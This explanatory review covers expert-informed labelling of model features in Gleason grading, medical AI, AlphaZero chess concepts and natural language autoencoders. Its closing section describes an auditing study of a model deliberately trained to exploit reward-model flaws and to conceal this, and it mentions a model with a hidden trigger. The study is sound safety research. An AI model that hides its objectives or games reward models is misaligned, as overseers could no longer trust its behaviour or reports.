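Pathologists judge by eye whether a gland in a prostate biopsy is "poorly formed", and they often disagree. No toolkit can settle the question, so labels for features in medical models depend on expert judgement more directly than labels in chemistry or code.

*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, November 2026), the most detailed attempt so far, used pathologists' drawings to name features in a system that grades prostate cancer. The pathologists had outlined structures in tissue images for an earlier project, and a training procedure matched features to those outlines without the pathologists ever looking at the features.

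### Gleason grading

Healthy prostate tissue contains well-shaped glands, which lose their shape as cancer becomes more aggressive. Pathologists sort cancerous tissue into three Gleason patterns. In pattern 3, the glands are separate and well formed. In pattern 4, they are poorly formed, fused or cribriform (full of holes like a sieve). In pattern 5, hardly any glands remain, and the cells lie in cords, in solid groups or singly, sometimes around an area of dead tissue (comedonecrosis).

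A biopsy's Gleason score adds its most extensive pattern to the highest other pattern. A biopsy with mostly pattern 3 and some pattern 4 scores 3 + 4 = 7. The score omits some useful details, such as the presence of cribriform glands, which tend to mean a worse outcome.

### From drawings to names

The drawings come from Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025), in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*. They recruited 54 pathologists from ten countries and prepared a list of terms for the structures that justify each Gleason pattern. Three pathologists independently outlined structures in each of 1,015 small tissue samples and labelled them with terms from the list. The researchers grouped these terms into nine classes. The pathologists could see which Gleason pattern earlier readers had assigned to an area. They were free to disagree,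 but seeing the earlier pattern probably made them agree more often.

Zafeiriou and colleagues started with UNI2-h, an existing model of tissue images, and trained an SAE with 2,048 features on its activations. Each activation covers a square of tissue about 32 micrometres wide. They then continued training the SAE on 812 of the annotated samples, with an added task: to predict, for each square and each class $c$, the fraction $y_c$ of the three readers who had marked that class. In outline, the prediction is

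$$p_c = \sigma\!\left(\sum_i g_{c,i}\,w_{c,i}\,f_i + b_c\right)$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $w_{c,i}$ is its weight, $b_c$ is an offset and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The gate $g_{c,i}$ determines whether class $c$ can use feature $i$ at all. The prediction error is the cross-entropy

$$-\left[\,y_c \ln p_c + (1-y_c)\ln(1-p_c)\,\right]$$

which is smallest when $p_c$ equals $y_c$. If two of the three readers marked a square as cribriform, a prediction of 0.67 costs 0.64 and an overconfident 0.9 costs 0.84. The training therefore preserves the readers' disagreement, which a majority vote would discard.

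A further penalty on open gates closes most of them. A feature gets the name of a class if its gate for that class ends above 0.5. This rule gave names to 69 features and left 1,979 unnamed. Some of the unnamed features may still respond to the same structures, because the penalty tends to close a class's gate for any feature that adds little to those the class already uses.

This procedure also changes the features. Simon and Zou compared a protein model's finished features with database concepts. Zafeiriou and colleagues instead adjusted the SAE until some features fitted the pathologists' terms, then trained a separate network to grade biopsies from all 2,048 features. The study therefore shows how to build a grading system that auditors can inspect, but not that UNI2-h's original features already corresponded to pathologists' concepts.

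### What the named features detect

To locate a structure, the researchers add up the strengths of its named features in each square. They tested these sums on samples from groups of readers whose drawings had played no part in the naming:

| Structure (Gleason pattern) | Named features | Features tied most closely to that structure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed glands (3) | 16 | 16 | 0.92 |
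| Cribriform glands (4) | 24 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands (4) | 17 | 10 | 0.76 |
| Cords (5) | 15 | 14 | 0.95 |
| Solid groups (5) | 12 | 3 | 0.94 |
| Comedonecrosis (5) | 5 | 1 | 0.72 |

The feature counts add up to more than 69 because some features have several names. The third column shows how many features in each set track that structure more closely than any other. Only three of the 12 "solid group" features track solid groups most closely, and most of the 12 are also in the cords set. The "solid group" set's high AUROC may therefore mainly reflect an ability to recognise pattern 5 tissue. An auditor who took each name literally would often be wrong about the pattern 5 features.

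The cribriform features also worked on biopsies from an outside hospital, with an AUROC of 0.849 (95% confidence interval 0.723 to 0.984). The interval is wide because the test images came from only 21 patients. When the comparison included only other pattern 4 tissue, as hard negatives, the AUROC was 0.789. An auditor should rely on this lower score to judge whether the features detect cribriform glands or just pattern 4.

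Naming features through drawings also avoids a problem in the Boltz-1 study, where many features disappeared when researchers retrained the SAE. Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated the alignment seven times, three of them with newly trained SAEs. The AUROC varied by less than 0.01 for five of the six structures, but ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 for comedonecrosis.

### Removing the named features

The researchers next set the named features for each Gleason pattern to zero and counted how many squares the grading network still assigned to that pattern. For comparison, they also set 20 random sets of unnamed features to zero, each the same size as the named set and with a similar firing frequency.

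| Gleason pattern | Features removed | Change, all 506 slides | Change, 100 slides | Random sets, same 100 slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.6% | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −48.7% | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −89.9% | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The grading network clearly depends on the named features, but the comparison with random sets doesn't show how much of the effect is specific to the named structures. The random sets match the named ones in how often they fire, but not in how strongly they fire on cancer. On tumour tissue, the 69 named features supply about 40% of the network's input, and a random set could supply much less. A fairer comparison would use unnamed features that fire equally strongly on tumours.

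The removals also provide little evidence about individual names. Removing the five comedonecrosis features eliminates 65% of pattern 5 predictions, but only one of those features tracks comedonecrosis better than it tracks anything else, so this is weak evidence that the network relies heavily on dead tissue. Removing the cord features eliminates 69% of the predictions and removing the solid-group features eliminates 81%, so the three sets clearly overlap.

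Removing all 34 named features leaves about half of the pattern 4 predictions unchanged. Zafeiriou and colleagues point out that pattern 4 is the broadest of the three patterns and that one of its structures, the glomeruloid gland, has no named features. These predictions could also depend on unnamed features that respond to cribriform or fused glands, or on something no pathologist would use for grading. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

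### Disagreement decides what gets a name

Three of the nine classes received no usable set of features: glomeruloid glands, single cells, and compressed or angular glands. Each of these had at most 1,362 squares marked by at least two readers, while every other class had at least 3,956. Rarity is only part of the reason, because compressed or angular glands were not among the rarest classes in the drawings, but readers seldom agreed on where they were.

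Mittmann and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_{\text{chance}}}{1 - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $P$ is how often two readers agree. The correction for chance agreement matters for rare structures. Suppose three pathologists check 100 images for single cells. In six images exactly one of them reports any, and in the other 94 none of them do. Two readers will agree 96% of the time, almost entirely because both usually report nothing. Chance agreement is 96.1%, so kappa is about −0.02.

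In the real data, kappa averaged 0.61 for well-formed glands, 0.50 for poorly formed glands, 0.18 for compressed glands and 0.15 for single cells. Agreement also fell as the terms became more specific. At least two of the three readers agreed on the Gleason pattern for 97.5% of the tissue area, on the category (one of nine structures or benign tissue) for 86.4%, and on the original detailed term for 67.8%. An auditor who asks experts for more precise labels should therefore expect less agreement.

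Pathologists often disagree even about the grade. In *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer*, 23 expert pathologists graded 90 biopsies. An AI system also graded 87 of these, and for 36 of the 87, fewer than two-thirds of the pathologists agreed on any one grade.

Three readers give only a rough estimate of expert opinion. If half of all pathologists would mark a given square as cribriform, three randomly chosen readers have a one-in-four chance of all agreeing. Training on many squares averages out some of this noise, but structures with few examples benefit less.

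### What the experts cost

Mittmann and colleagues worked with the pathologists from March to October 2023 and offered them co-authorship as compensation. The dataset includes annotations from 42 of the 47 pathologists who worked on the detailed drawings, with an average of about 72 images each. Some pathologists dropped out or skipped images, and the researchers had to discard 165 of the 1,180 eligible images because too few pathologists had annotated them.

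Few auditing teams could organise this for every model they inspect. But drawings describe the tissue, so they can be reused with any model that can process the image. Feature labels can't be reused this way, because a label written for feature 1,204 of one SAE is useless for the next SAE. Zafeiriou and colleagues named their features without asking pathologists for any new work.

### What falls outside the list

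The pathologists could type their own description if no term on the list fitted. Mittmann and colleagues later replaced these descriptions with the nearest term on the list. This is reasonable for training, because a model cannot learn a description that appears only once. But it is a drawback for an audit, because an expert might have recorded something unexpected in the replaced descriptions.

The alignment step narrows the search further because it can only assign names from the list. The unnamed features account for more than half of the activation on tumour tissue, and pathologists have not examined what these features represent.

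Some of these features may respond to how a laboratory prepared the image. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on prostate cancer images from two scanning setups, with matched images from both. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two setups apart and ranked the features by how much the classifier relied on them. Switching off the highest-ranked features made predictions of relapse more reliable on images prepared or scanned in other ways. Finding these features did not require a pathologist, because the matched images hold the content fixed, as Karne's two Serbian alphabets do.

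Zafeiriou and colleagues' own results give them a reason to look for such features. They measured their system's agreement with two pathologists using a kappa score that gives partial credit for near misses. The scores were 0.80 and 0.75 on images from a Leica scanner, but fell to 0.66 and 0.63 on Hamamatsu scans of biopsies from the same collection. The researchers suspect that the problem arises in UNI2-h, before the SAE. An auditor who read only the named features would not find the cause, because the names describe gland shapes.

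### Doctors predicting when a feature fires

Experts can also check labels that a language model has written. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison did this for a medical search system in November 2026. The system converts questions and documents into lists of numbers and finds documents whose numbers resemble the question's. Their SAE has 3,072 features, and up to 64 of them fire on any one text. MedGemma, a medical language model from Google, wrote the labels.

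Five medical experts each saw 30 labels, each paired with a passage, and rated on a four-point scale whether the labeled feature would fire on that passage. The feature did fire in half of the pairs. The experts' average ratings correlated at 0.81 with the correct answers and classified 27 of the 30 pairs correctly. In all three errors, the feature fired but the experts predicted that it would not.

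This supports the labels tested, but Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features from the 60 with the best automated scores, about 2% of the dictionary. When MedGemma judged a wider range of features on the same collection, the correlation was only 0.44. The doctors had easier features, so we can't conclude from these two figures that they are better judges than MedGemma. With only 30 passages, the 95% confidence interval for the experts' accuracy is also wide, from about 74% to 97%.

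The test doesn't show that medical training helped, either. Nobody without medical training took it, and labels such as "bone", "kidney stones" and "quality of life" are easy for anyone to apply. Anyone could also spot some of the faulty labels. For example, a feature labelled "pandemic impact" fires on the question "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?", so it may respond to questions about impact in general.

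### A radiology model with a language model as judge

MAIRA-2 is a Microsoft model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16,384 features on it and had GPT-4o write and score the features' labels. They considered GPT-4o unreliable at reading X-rays, so they gave it only the accompanying text, with a placeholder for each image.

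Only 288 features (1.8%) had labels with an F1 above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. The successful labels include chest tubes, surgical clips and a raised diaphragm. A label so broad that the judge always predicts the feature will fire would score 0.67, so the 0.5 that Bouzid and colleagues treat as the score for guessing is too low a baseline for vague labels. Many of the labels were vague. For example, GPT-4o gave 17 features the same description, "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings".

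The low share of good labels could mean that most features have no clear meaning, or that their meaning is visible in the X-ray but not in the text. Adding the written findings for each X-ray did not increase the number of good labels, but those findings contain only what a radiologist chose to report. Radiologists could help distinguish the two explanations by looking at the X-rays that activate a sample of the 7,500 low-scoring features.

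A radiologist might also have judged the next experiment differently from GPT-4o. Bouzid and colleagues amplified 67 features, most of them with high label scores, and used GPT-4o to judge whether MAIRA-2's reports changed as expected from the features' labels. Unrelated changes were more common than expected ones. Amplifying a feature labelled "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery" added a collapsed lung and other findings to a report, and GPT-4o scored the changes as almost entirely unrelated to the label. But a newly discovered collapsed lung is a typical reason for a radiologist to phone a colleague immediately, so the feature may represent urgent findings, of which the phone call is one sign.

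In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) gave MedGemma CT and MRI scans and had it label the 100 most consistent features of each of two image models. A second copy of MedGemma then picked the right label out of five for 70 features of one model and 83 of the other. Guessing would get about 20 right. The wrong options were labels of other features, so recognising the part of the body may often have been enough to pick the right one. Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation "a key next step".

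### Experts compared with non-experts

No published study appears to have had experts and non-experts label the same SAE features, which would be the most direct test of whether expertise improves labels. The nearest evidence is from Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021). Their paper, *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, studied a model that predicts survival from images of tumours.

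Wulczyn and colleagues first tried to explain the model's risk scores with a fixed list of things doctors already record, such as tumour stage, age and sex, but these explained only 18% of the variation. They then used a program to sort small pieces of the images into 200 groups by visual similarity. The groups explained 73% to 80% of the variation, and ten of them explained about 60%. Three pathologists examined those ten and described what each one showed. Because the program formed the groups before anyone named them, the pathologists were not limited to a fixed list of terms.

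The group with the highest risk scores showed small clusters of cancer cells next to fat. The researchers asked two pathologists and three non-pathologists to look for this feature in 200 image patches. The pathologists were right on 87.0% and 90.5% of the patches, and the others on 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%. This suggests that recognising a distinctive feature may need little expertise once someone has identified it. The results do not show that the non-pathologists were better, because only five people took part and each score has a margin of error of about four points.

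Expertise mattered more in interpreting the feature. Tumours that grow through the bowel wall reach fat, and doctors already use the depth of invasion to stage the cancer, so the feature might simply have reflected the stage. Wulczyn and colleagues checked this by comparing only tumours with the same recorded depth category, and the feature still predicted survival. Someone who didn't know how doctors stage bowel cancer would be unlikely to think of this check. A later analysis of more than 4,000 patients, *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, also found that tumours in direct contact with fat cells were more common among patients whom a deep-learning model had rated high-risk.

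A study of labelling could give pathologists and non-pathologists the same image patches for each feature and test their labels on hard negatives. The judge applying the labels would also need to know pathology, because a judge who had never heard of cribriform glands could not apply a pathologist's label correctly and might give a higher score to a vaguer label in everyday words.

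## Chess concepts tested on grandmasters

Pathologists can name a feature when it matches something they already look for in tissue. DeepMind's program AlphaZero plays chess better than any human, so it may have learned things no grandmaster would recognise.

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. A search procedure uses the network to explore continuations before choosing a move.

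### Probing for concepts that players already have

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes on the network's activations. They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for ideas such as king safety and mobility. They added 116 of their own, including forks and pins. Because a program can compute each concept, they could label 100,000 positions from human games without asking a chess player.

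The probes recovered many of these concepts. A probe on the tenth layer of a trained network explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. AlphaZero had therefore developed something close to several human concepts on its own.

A probe can only find a concept that someone has already written down. For most concepts, accuracy stopped rising about halfway through the network's 20 main layers. The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), concludes that the list covers only the earlier layers and that understanding the later ones will take new methods. Even a successful probe may be detecting a different property that tends to accompany the concept.

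The probes' errors gave one hint that the list was incomplete. The largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score included 12 positions that the probe rated as better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The network apparently looks ahead to the capture, which Stockfish handles in its search instead of its formula. A chess player could spot this pattern from a dozen diagrams, but would find it much harder to recognize an idea that no player has had.

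### Finding a direction without a label

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts by starting from AlphaZero's choices. From a given position, AlphaZero's search prefers one sequence of moves and rejects others. This supplies the contrast without anyone having to mark the concept beforehand, as someone had to in the DNA used for contrastive search in Evo 2. The reason for AlphaZero's preference, if there is one, may correspond to a direction in its activations.

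Let $\mathbf{z}_t^+$ be the activation after $t$ moves of the preferred sequence and $\mathbf{z}_t^-$ the activation after $t$ moves of a rejected one. The concept is the vector $\mathbf{v}$ that solves

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \|\mathbf{v}\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^+ \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

The constraint requires the preferred sequence to score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. The term $\|\mathbf{v}\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $\mathbf{v}$, and minimising it pushes most entries to zero. As written, the problem has the useless solution $\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{0}$, which meets every constraint and has the smallest possible sum. A working version needs an additional condition,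 such as a margin by which the preferred sequence must outscore the rejected one.

Suppose an invented network describes each position with two numbers. The preferred move leads to $(3, 1)$ and the rejected move to $(1, 2)$, and the margin is 1. The constraint is then

$$(3v_1 + v_2) - (v_1 + 2v_2) = 2v_1 - v_2 \ge 1$$

The solution with the smallest $L_1$ norm is $\mathbf{v} = (0.5, 0)$, whose norm is 0.5. Using only the second number would require $v_2 = -1$, which doubles the norm. With a single pair of positions, the method selects the number that differs most between them.

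In a second pair, $(2, 1)$ is preferred to $(2, 3)$. Both vectors have the same first number, so the old solution fails. The new constraint is $-2v_2 \ge 1$, and the smallest vector that satisfies both constraints is $(0.25, -0.5)$. Each extra pair rules out some vectors that fitted the earlier pairs by accident.

Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts in two layers where each activation has 16,384 numbers. They followed each sequence for five or ten moves, counting each player's move separately, and for the longer sequences also used rejected alternatives that branch off later. One starting position therefore gives at most a few dozen constraints, and some vector of 16,384 numbers will nearly always satisfy them. The researchers accept that many of their vectors represent familiar ideas or apply only to a single position.

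The researchers first tried the method on known concepts. For puzzles that chess experts had grouped by theme, the constraints held in 92% of new cases at one of the two layers. Amplifying the more accurate directions made the network find the right move more often, which is evidence that it uses them. They do not report the same experiment for the unnamed concepts.

### Teachability and novelty

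To find concepts that a strong player might not know, the researchers compared the final AlphaZero with an earlier version rated 75 Elo points lower. Under the standard Elo formula, the final version would score about 61% against the earlier one. They kept 3,974 positions in which the two versions chose different moves and searched those positions for concepts.

They then tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. For each concept, they collected other positions, called prototypes, in which the same vector favoured AlphaZero's preferred sequence. The student was a version of AlphaZero from much earlier in training, which chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

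Any lesson from a much stronger player might help, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. For the concepts shown in the paper, students taught with prototypes learned the concept faster than those taught with random positions. But the prototype-taught students also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes taught some general chess too. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

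The second filter tested whether a concept was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from grandmaster games through the network and extracted the main directions in its activations, $\mathbf{u}^h_1, \mathbf{u}^h_2, \dots$ They did the same with AlphaZero's games to get $\mathbf{u}^a_1, \mathbf{u}^a_2, \dots$ The novelty score compares how well the first $k$ directions of each kind can rebuild the concept:

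$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\|\mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf{u}^h_i\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|\mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf{u}^a_i\Big\|^2$$

If the human directions leave an error of 0.5 and AlphaZero's leave 0.3, the score is 0.2. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every $k$ tested, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

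The novelty filter is the weaker of the two. The concepts came from AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games had a built-in advantage. The score also measures what happens in human games rather than what humans know, and grandmasters may understand an idea well but rarely get a position in which to use it.

### Four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round, and no two players had the same set of concepts. They worked at home in three phases:

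1. For two hours, they chose a move in each puzzle and wrote down their reasoning.
2. For one hour, they studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles.
3. For two hours, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave the wrong reason for it.

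| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The journal article gives the last player's gain as 6 points, which would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

In a puzzle for one concept, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough that White could later give up the queen and still have the better position. After seeing the continuation, the grandmaster called the move to g5 "clever as it provokes h6". This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson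 and two of the four afterwards.

Other comments give less support to the idea that the concepts were new. One player described an AlphaZero plan as "technically strong" but still within a "human perspective". Another objected to a move that forced an immediate draw, because other moves carried no risk and gave the opponent a chance to go wrong. "An engine doesn't understand the concept of practical play," the player wrote. The scoring counted such disagreements as errors. It could also penalise a player for choosing an equally good move, since the researchers did not require AlphaZero's choice to be clearly better than the alternatives.

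### Learning, practice or easier puzzles

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But that average amounts to a total gain of 11 puzzles, and with this mix of rises, ties and falls, the standard error must be at least 0.32. The 95% confidence interval would then span at least 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles, approximately. An improvement is still likely, but its size is very uncertain.

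The larger problem is that the study had no control group. By the third phase, the players had practised on a dozen or more puzzles and seen AlphaZero's answers to all of them. They may have learned that the answer was often a quiet, counterintuitive move, which would help them solve puzzles on any concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think players of this strength look for such moves anyway. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random.

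When the researchers taught networks, they controlled for general learning by giving some student networks random positions. They could also have controlled for it with people, even with only four players. For example, each player could have solved puzzles for four concepts before and after the lesson but studied AlphaZero's answers for only two of them. Practice and a feel for AlphaZero's style should help with all four, so a larger gain on the two taught concepts would be evidence that the player had learned them.

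Kramnik had also co-written the earlier probing study and analysed AlphaZero's games for it, so at least one player already knew AlphaZero's style well. This probably raised his score in the first phase and left him less room to improve.

### Teaching a concept before naming it

The grandmaster study tested whether people who had studied a set of examples could predict what the model would do in new cases, whereas most tests of a feature's meaning start with a label. With a proper control group, success would show that the examples have something learnable in common, even if nobody could yet describe it. An auditor could use this kind of test to decide which unnamed features an expert should examine.

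Naming a concept afterwards can still be difficult. Schut and colleagues describe the bishop concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, which would fit many good chess moves. They also used a statistical model to link their concepts to known ones, and it linked the bishop concept to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But the model linked 29% of all possible pairs of concepts, so a single link provides little information.

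Language models also struggle to name chess ideas. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) showed eight models positions that followed a strong move and positions that followed a weaker one, and asked them to write a short program that returned "true" only for the first group. A third group, the hard negatives, contained positions in which the player had made the strong move but lost the advantage later. A program's score was its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups, so one that always returned "true" scored zero. The models' average scores ranged from 3% to 17%. Scores were often low because the models had picked an incidental detail, such as a black pawn on d6. When the models could choose from ideas already tested on 200,000 other positions, their averages rose to between 17% and 30%. They were explaining an engine's moves rather than a network's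 activations, but an automated labeler for a chess network would face the same difficulty.

Teaching also requires a clear measure of success. The grandmasters' scores measured agreement with AlphaZero, which is reasonable because its moves win games. In medicine, a model may be wrong in ways nobody has noticed. If a cancer classifier responded to the type of scanner, pathologists who studied its decisions could learn to predict them, and their scores would rise just as the grandmasters' did. The auditor would need patient outcomes to tell whether the pathologists had learned something about cancer.

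### Human concepts with the pieces rearranged

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) uses Chess960 to test whether the human-like concepts in a chess network depend on familiar positions. In Chess960, the pieces on each player's back row start in a random arrangement. The other rules are nearly the same, so ideas such as controlling the centre still apply, but memorised openings do not. The network has 270 million parameters and plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search, but is much weaker at Chess960.

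Strong players selected 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. The researchers trained probes on ordinary chess and tested them on both games. These are the results for a version of Schut and colleagues' method, where guessing would score 50%:

| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
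| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than understanding the concepts. However, their results show drops of 1.5 to 12 percentage points across the three kinds of probe they tried. The average in the table falls from 82% to 74%, so about three-quarters of the advantage over guessing remains. The concepts are less robust than they look in ordinary chess, but they do not depend entirely on familiar openings.

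Some of the drop may come from how the positions were chosen rather than from the network. The ordinary positions came from an existing puzzle collection, while the Chess960 positions were chosen by different experts, who may have had a different idea of what counts as an outpost. Karne could avoid this problem in Serbian because the same sentence can be written in two alphabets. A fairer test in chess would have the same experts choose the positions for both games.

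The probes' accuracy also fell deeper in the network, from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards "alien" representations. McGrath and colleagues saw a similar decline for some concepts in AlphaZero and suggested a simpler explanation, that the network uses the information to compute something else and then discards it or stores it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) measures how the moves favoured at each layer would change concepts such as king safety, rather than relying on probes. This can show that the moves favoured at a layer make the king safer even where a probe for king safety fails.

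## Language models that explain their own activations or run the investigation

The language models that labeled features in the earlier cases worked from evidence outside the network, such as passages of text, protein records or medical images on which a feature fired. A newer kind of labeler takes the activation itself as input and describes it in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes labelers of this kind trained for several of Anthropic's Claude models. Other researchers have had language models run the whole investigation, from designing experiments to writing the conclusions. In both approaches, the auditor no longer has to name anything but still has to judge whether the description is true.

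### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone. It keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, so it outputs an activation instead of a next word.

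Write $\mathbf{h}$ for the activation, $z$ for the verbalizer's text and $R(z)$ for the reconstruction. Training tries to minimise the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid \mathbf{h})}\,\|\mathbf{h} - R(z)\|^2$$

The second average is there because the verbalizer $V$ picks its words partly at random and can describe the same activation in different ways. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$:

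$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the autoencoder's error is 0.24, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. The autoencoders in the study reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, writing descriptions and becoming more likely to produce the ones that lead to better reconstructions. The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving.

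To prevent this, the researchers gave both parts a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote down its guesses about what another language model would have to keep track of to predict the next word. The researchers first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on these guesses, which brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and only then trained them on reconstruction.

The two parts could still have developed a private code. To check, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

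### What a copy of the model knows

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, so it begins with everything that model has learned about subjects such as Korean history or organic chemistry. An auditor without expertise in these subjects gets a plain-English description from a verbalizer that may have it.

The same design could leave gaps, because if the model cannot put some of its information into words, its copy probably can't either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot state its hidden trigger, although other methods can detect the trigger in its activations. They add that this does not seem to have been a barrier in their audits so far. But an auditor who relied on the descriptions would not know what they had left out, so the absence of known failures is weak evidence that nothing important is missing.

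The method also requires a model that can write prose. A copy of ESM-2 produces amino acids and a copy of Evo 2 produces DNA bases, so neither could serve as a verbalizer. An auditor could train a separate language model to describe their activations, but that model would not start with the protein or DNA model's knowledge. RumiFold, the chat model that folds proteins and answers questions about them, would be a more natural candidate.

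### The replies in Russian

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about suicide, mentioned vodka and received a reply in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word did not cause the switch.

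The researchers examined five such conversations, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions named each language. The language of the eventual reply appeared regularly long before the reply began, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. The model seemed to have inferred from slight, misleading cues that the user's first language was not English.

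This suggested that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. Such examples would teach the model to guess a writer's "real" language and reply in it. The researchers searched the training data and found examples like this.

The descriptions had led to a specific, correct prediction about something outside the model. That is better evidence than a high label score, though retraining without the faulty examples would test the cause more directly. The auditors didn't need to read Russian, because the descriptions were in English and a program could count the names of languages. But they would not have thought of a half-translated example without knowing how companies assemble training data, which was their own area of expertise.

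### An audit for a hidden objective

Anthropic researchers had earlier built a model with a known secret to test auditing methods. They trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so.

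Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent questioned a model that exploited flaws in reward models, inspected the model's activations and wrote a report. It succeeded if it established that the model knew it was exploiting these flaws. Agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

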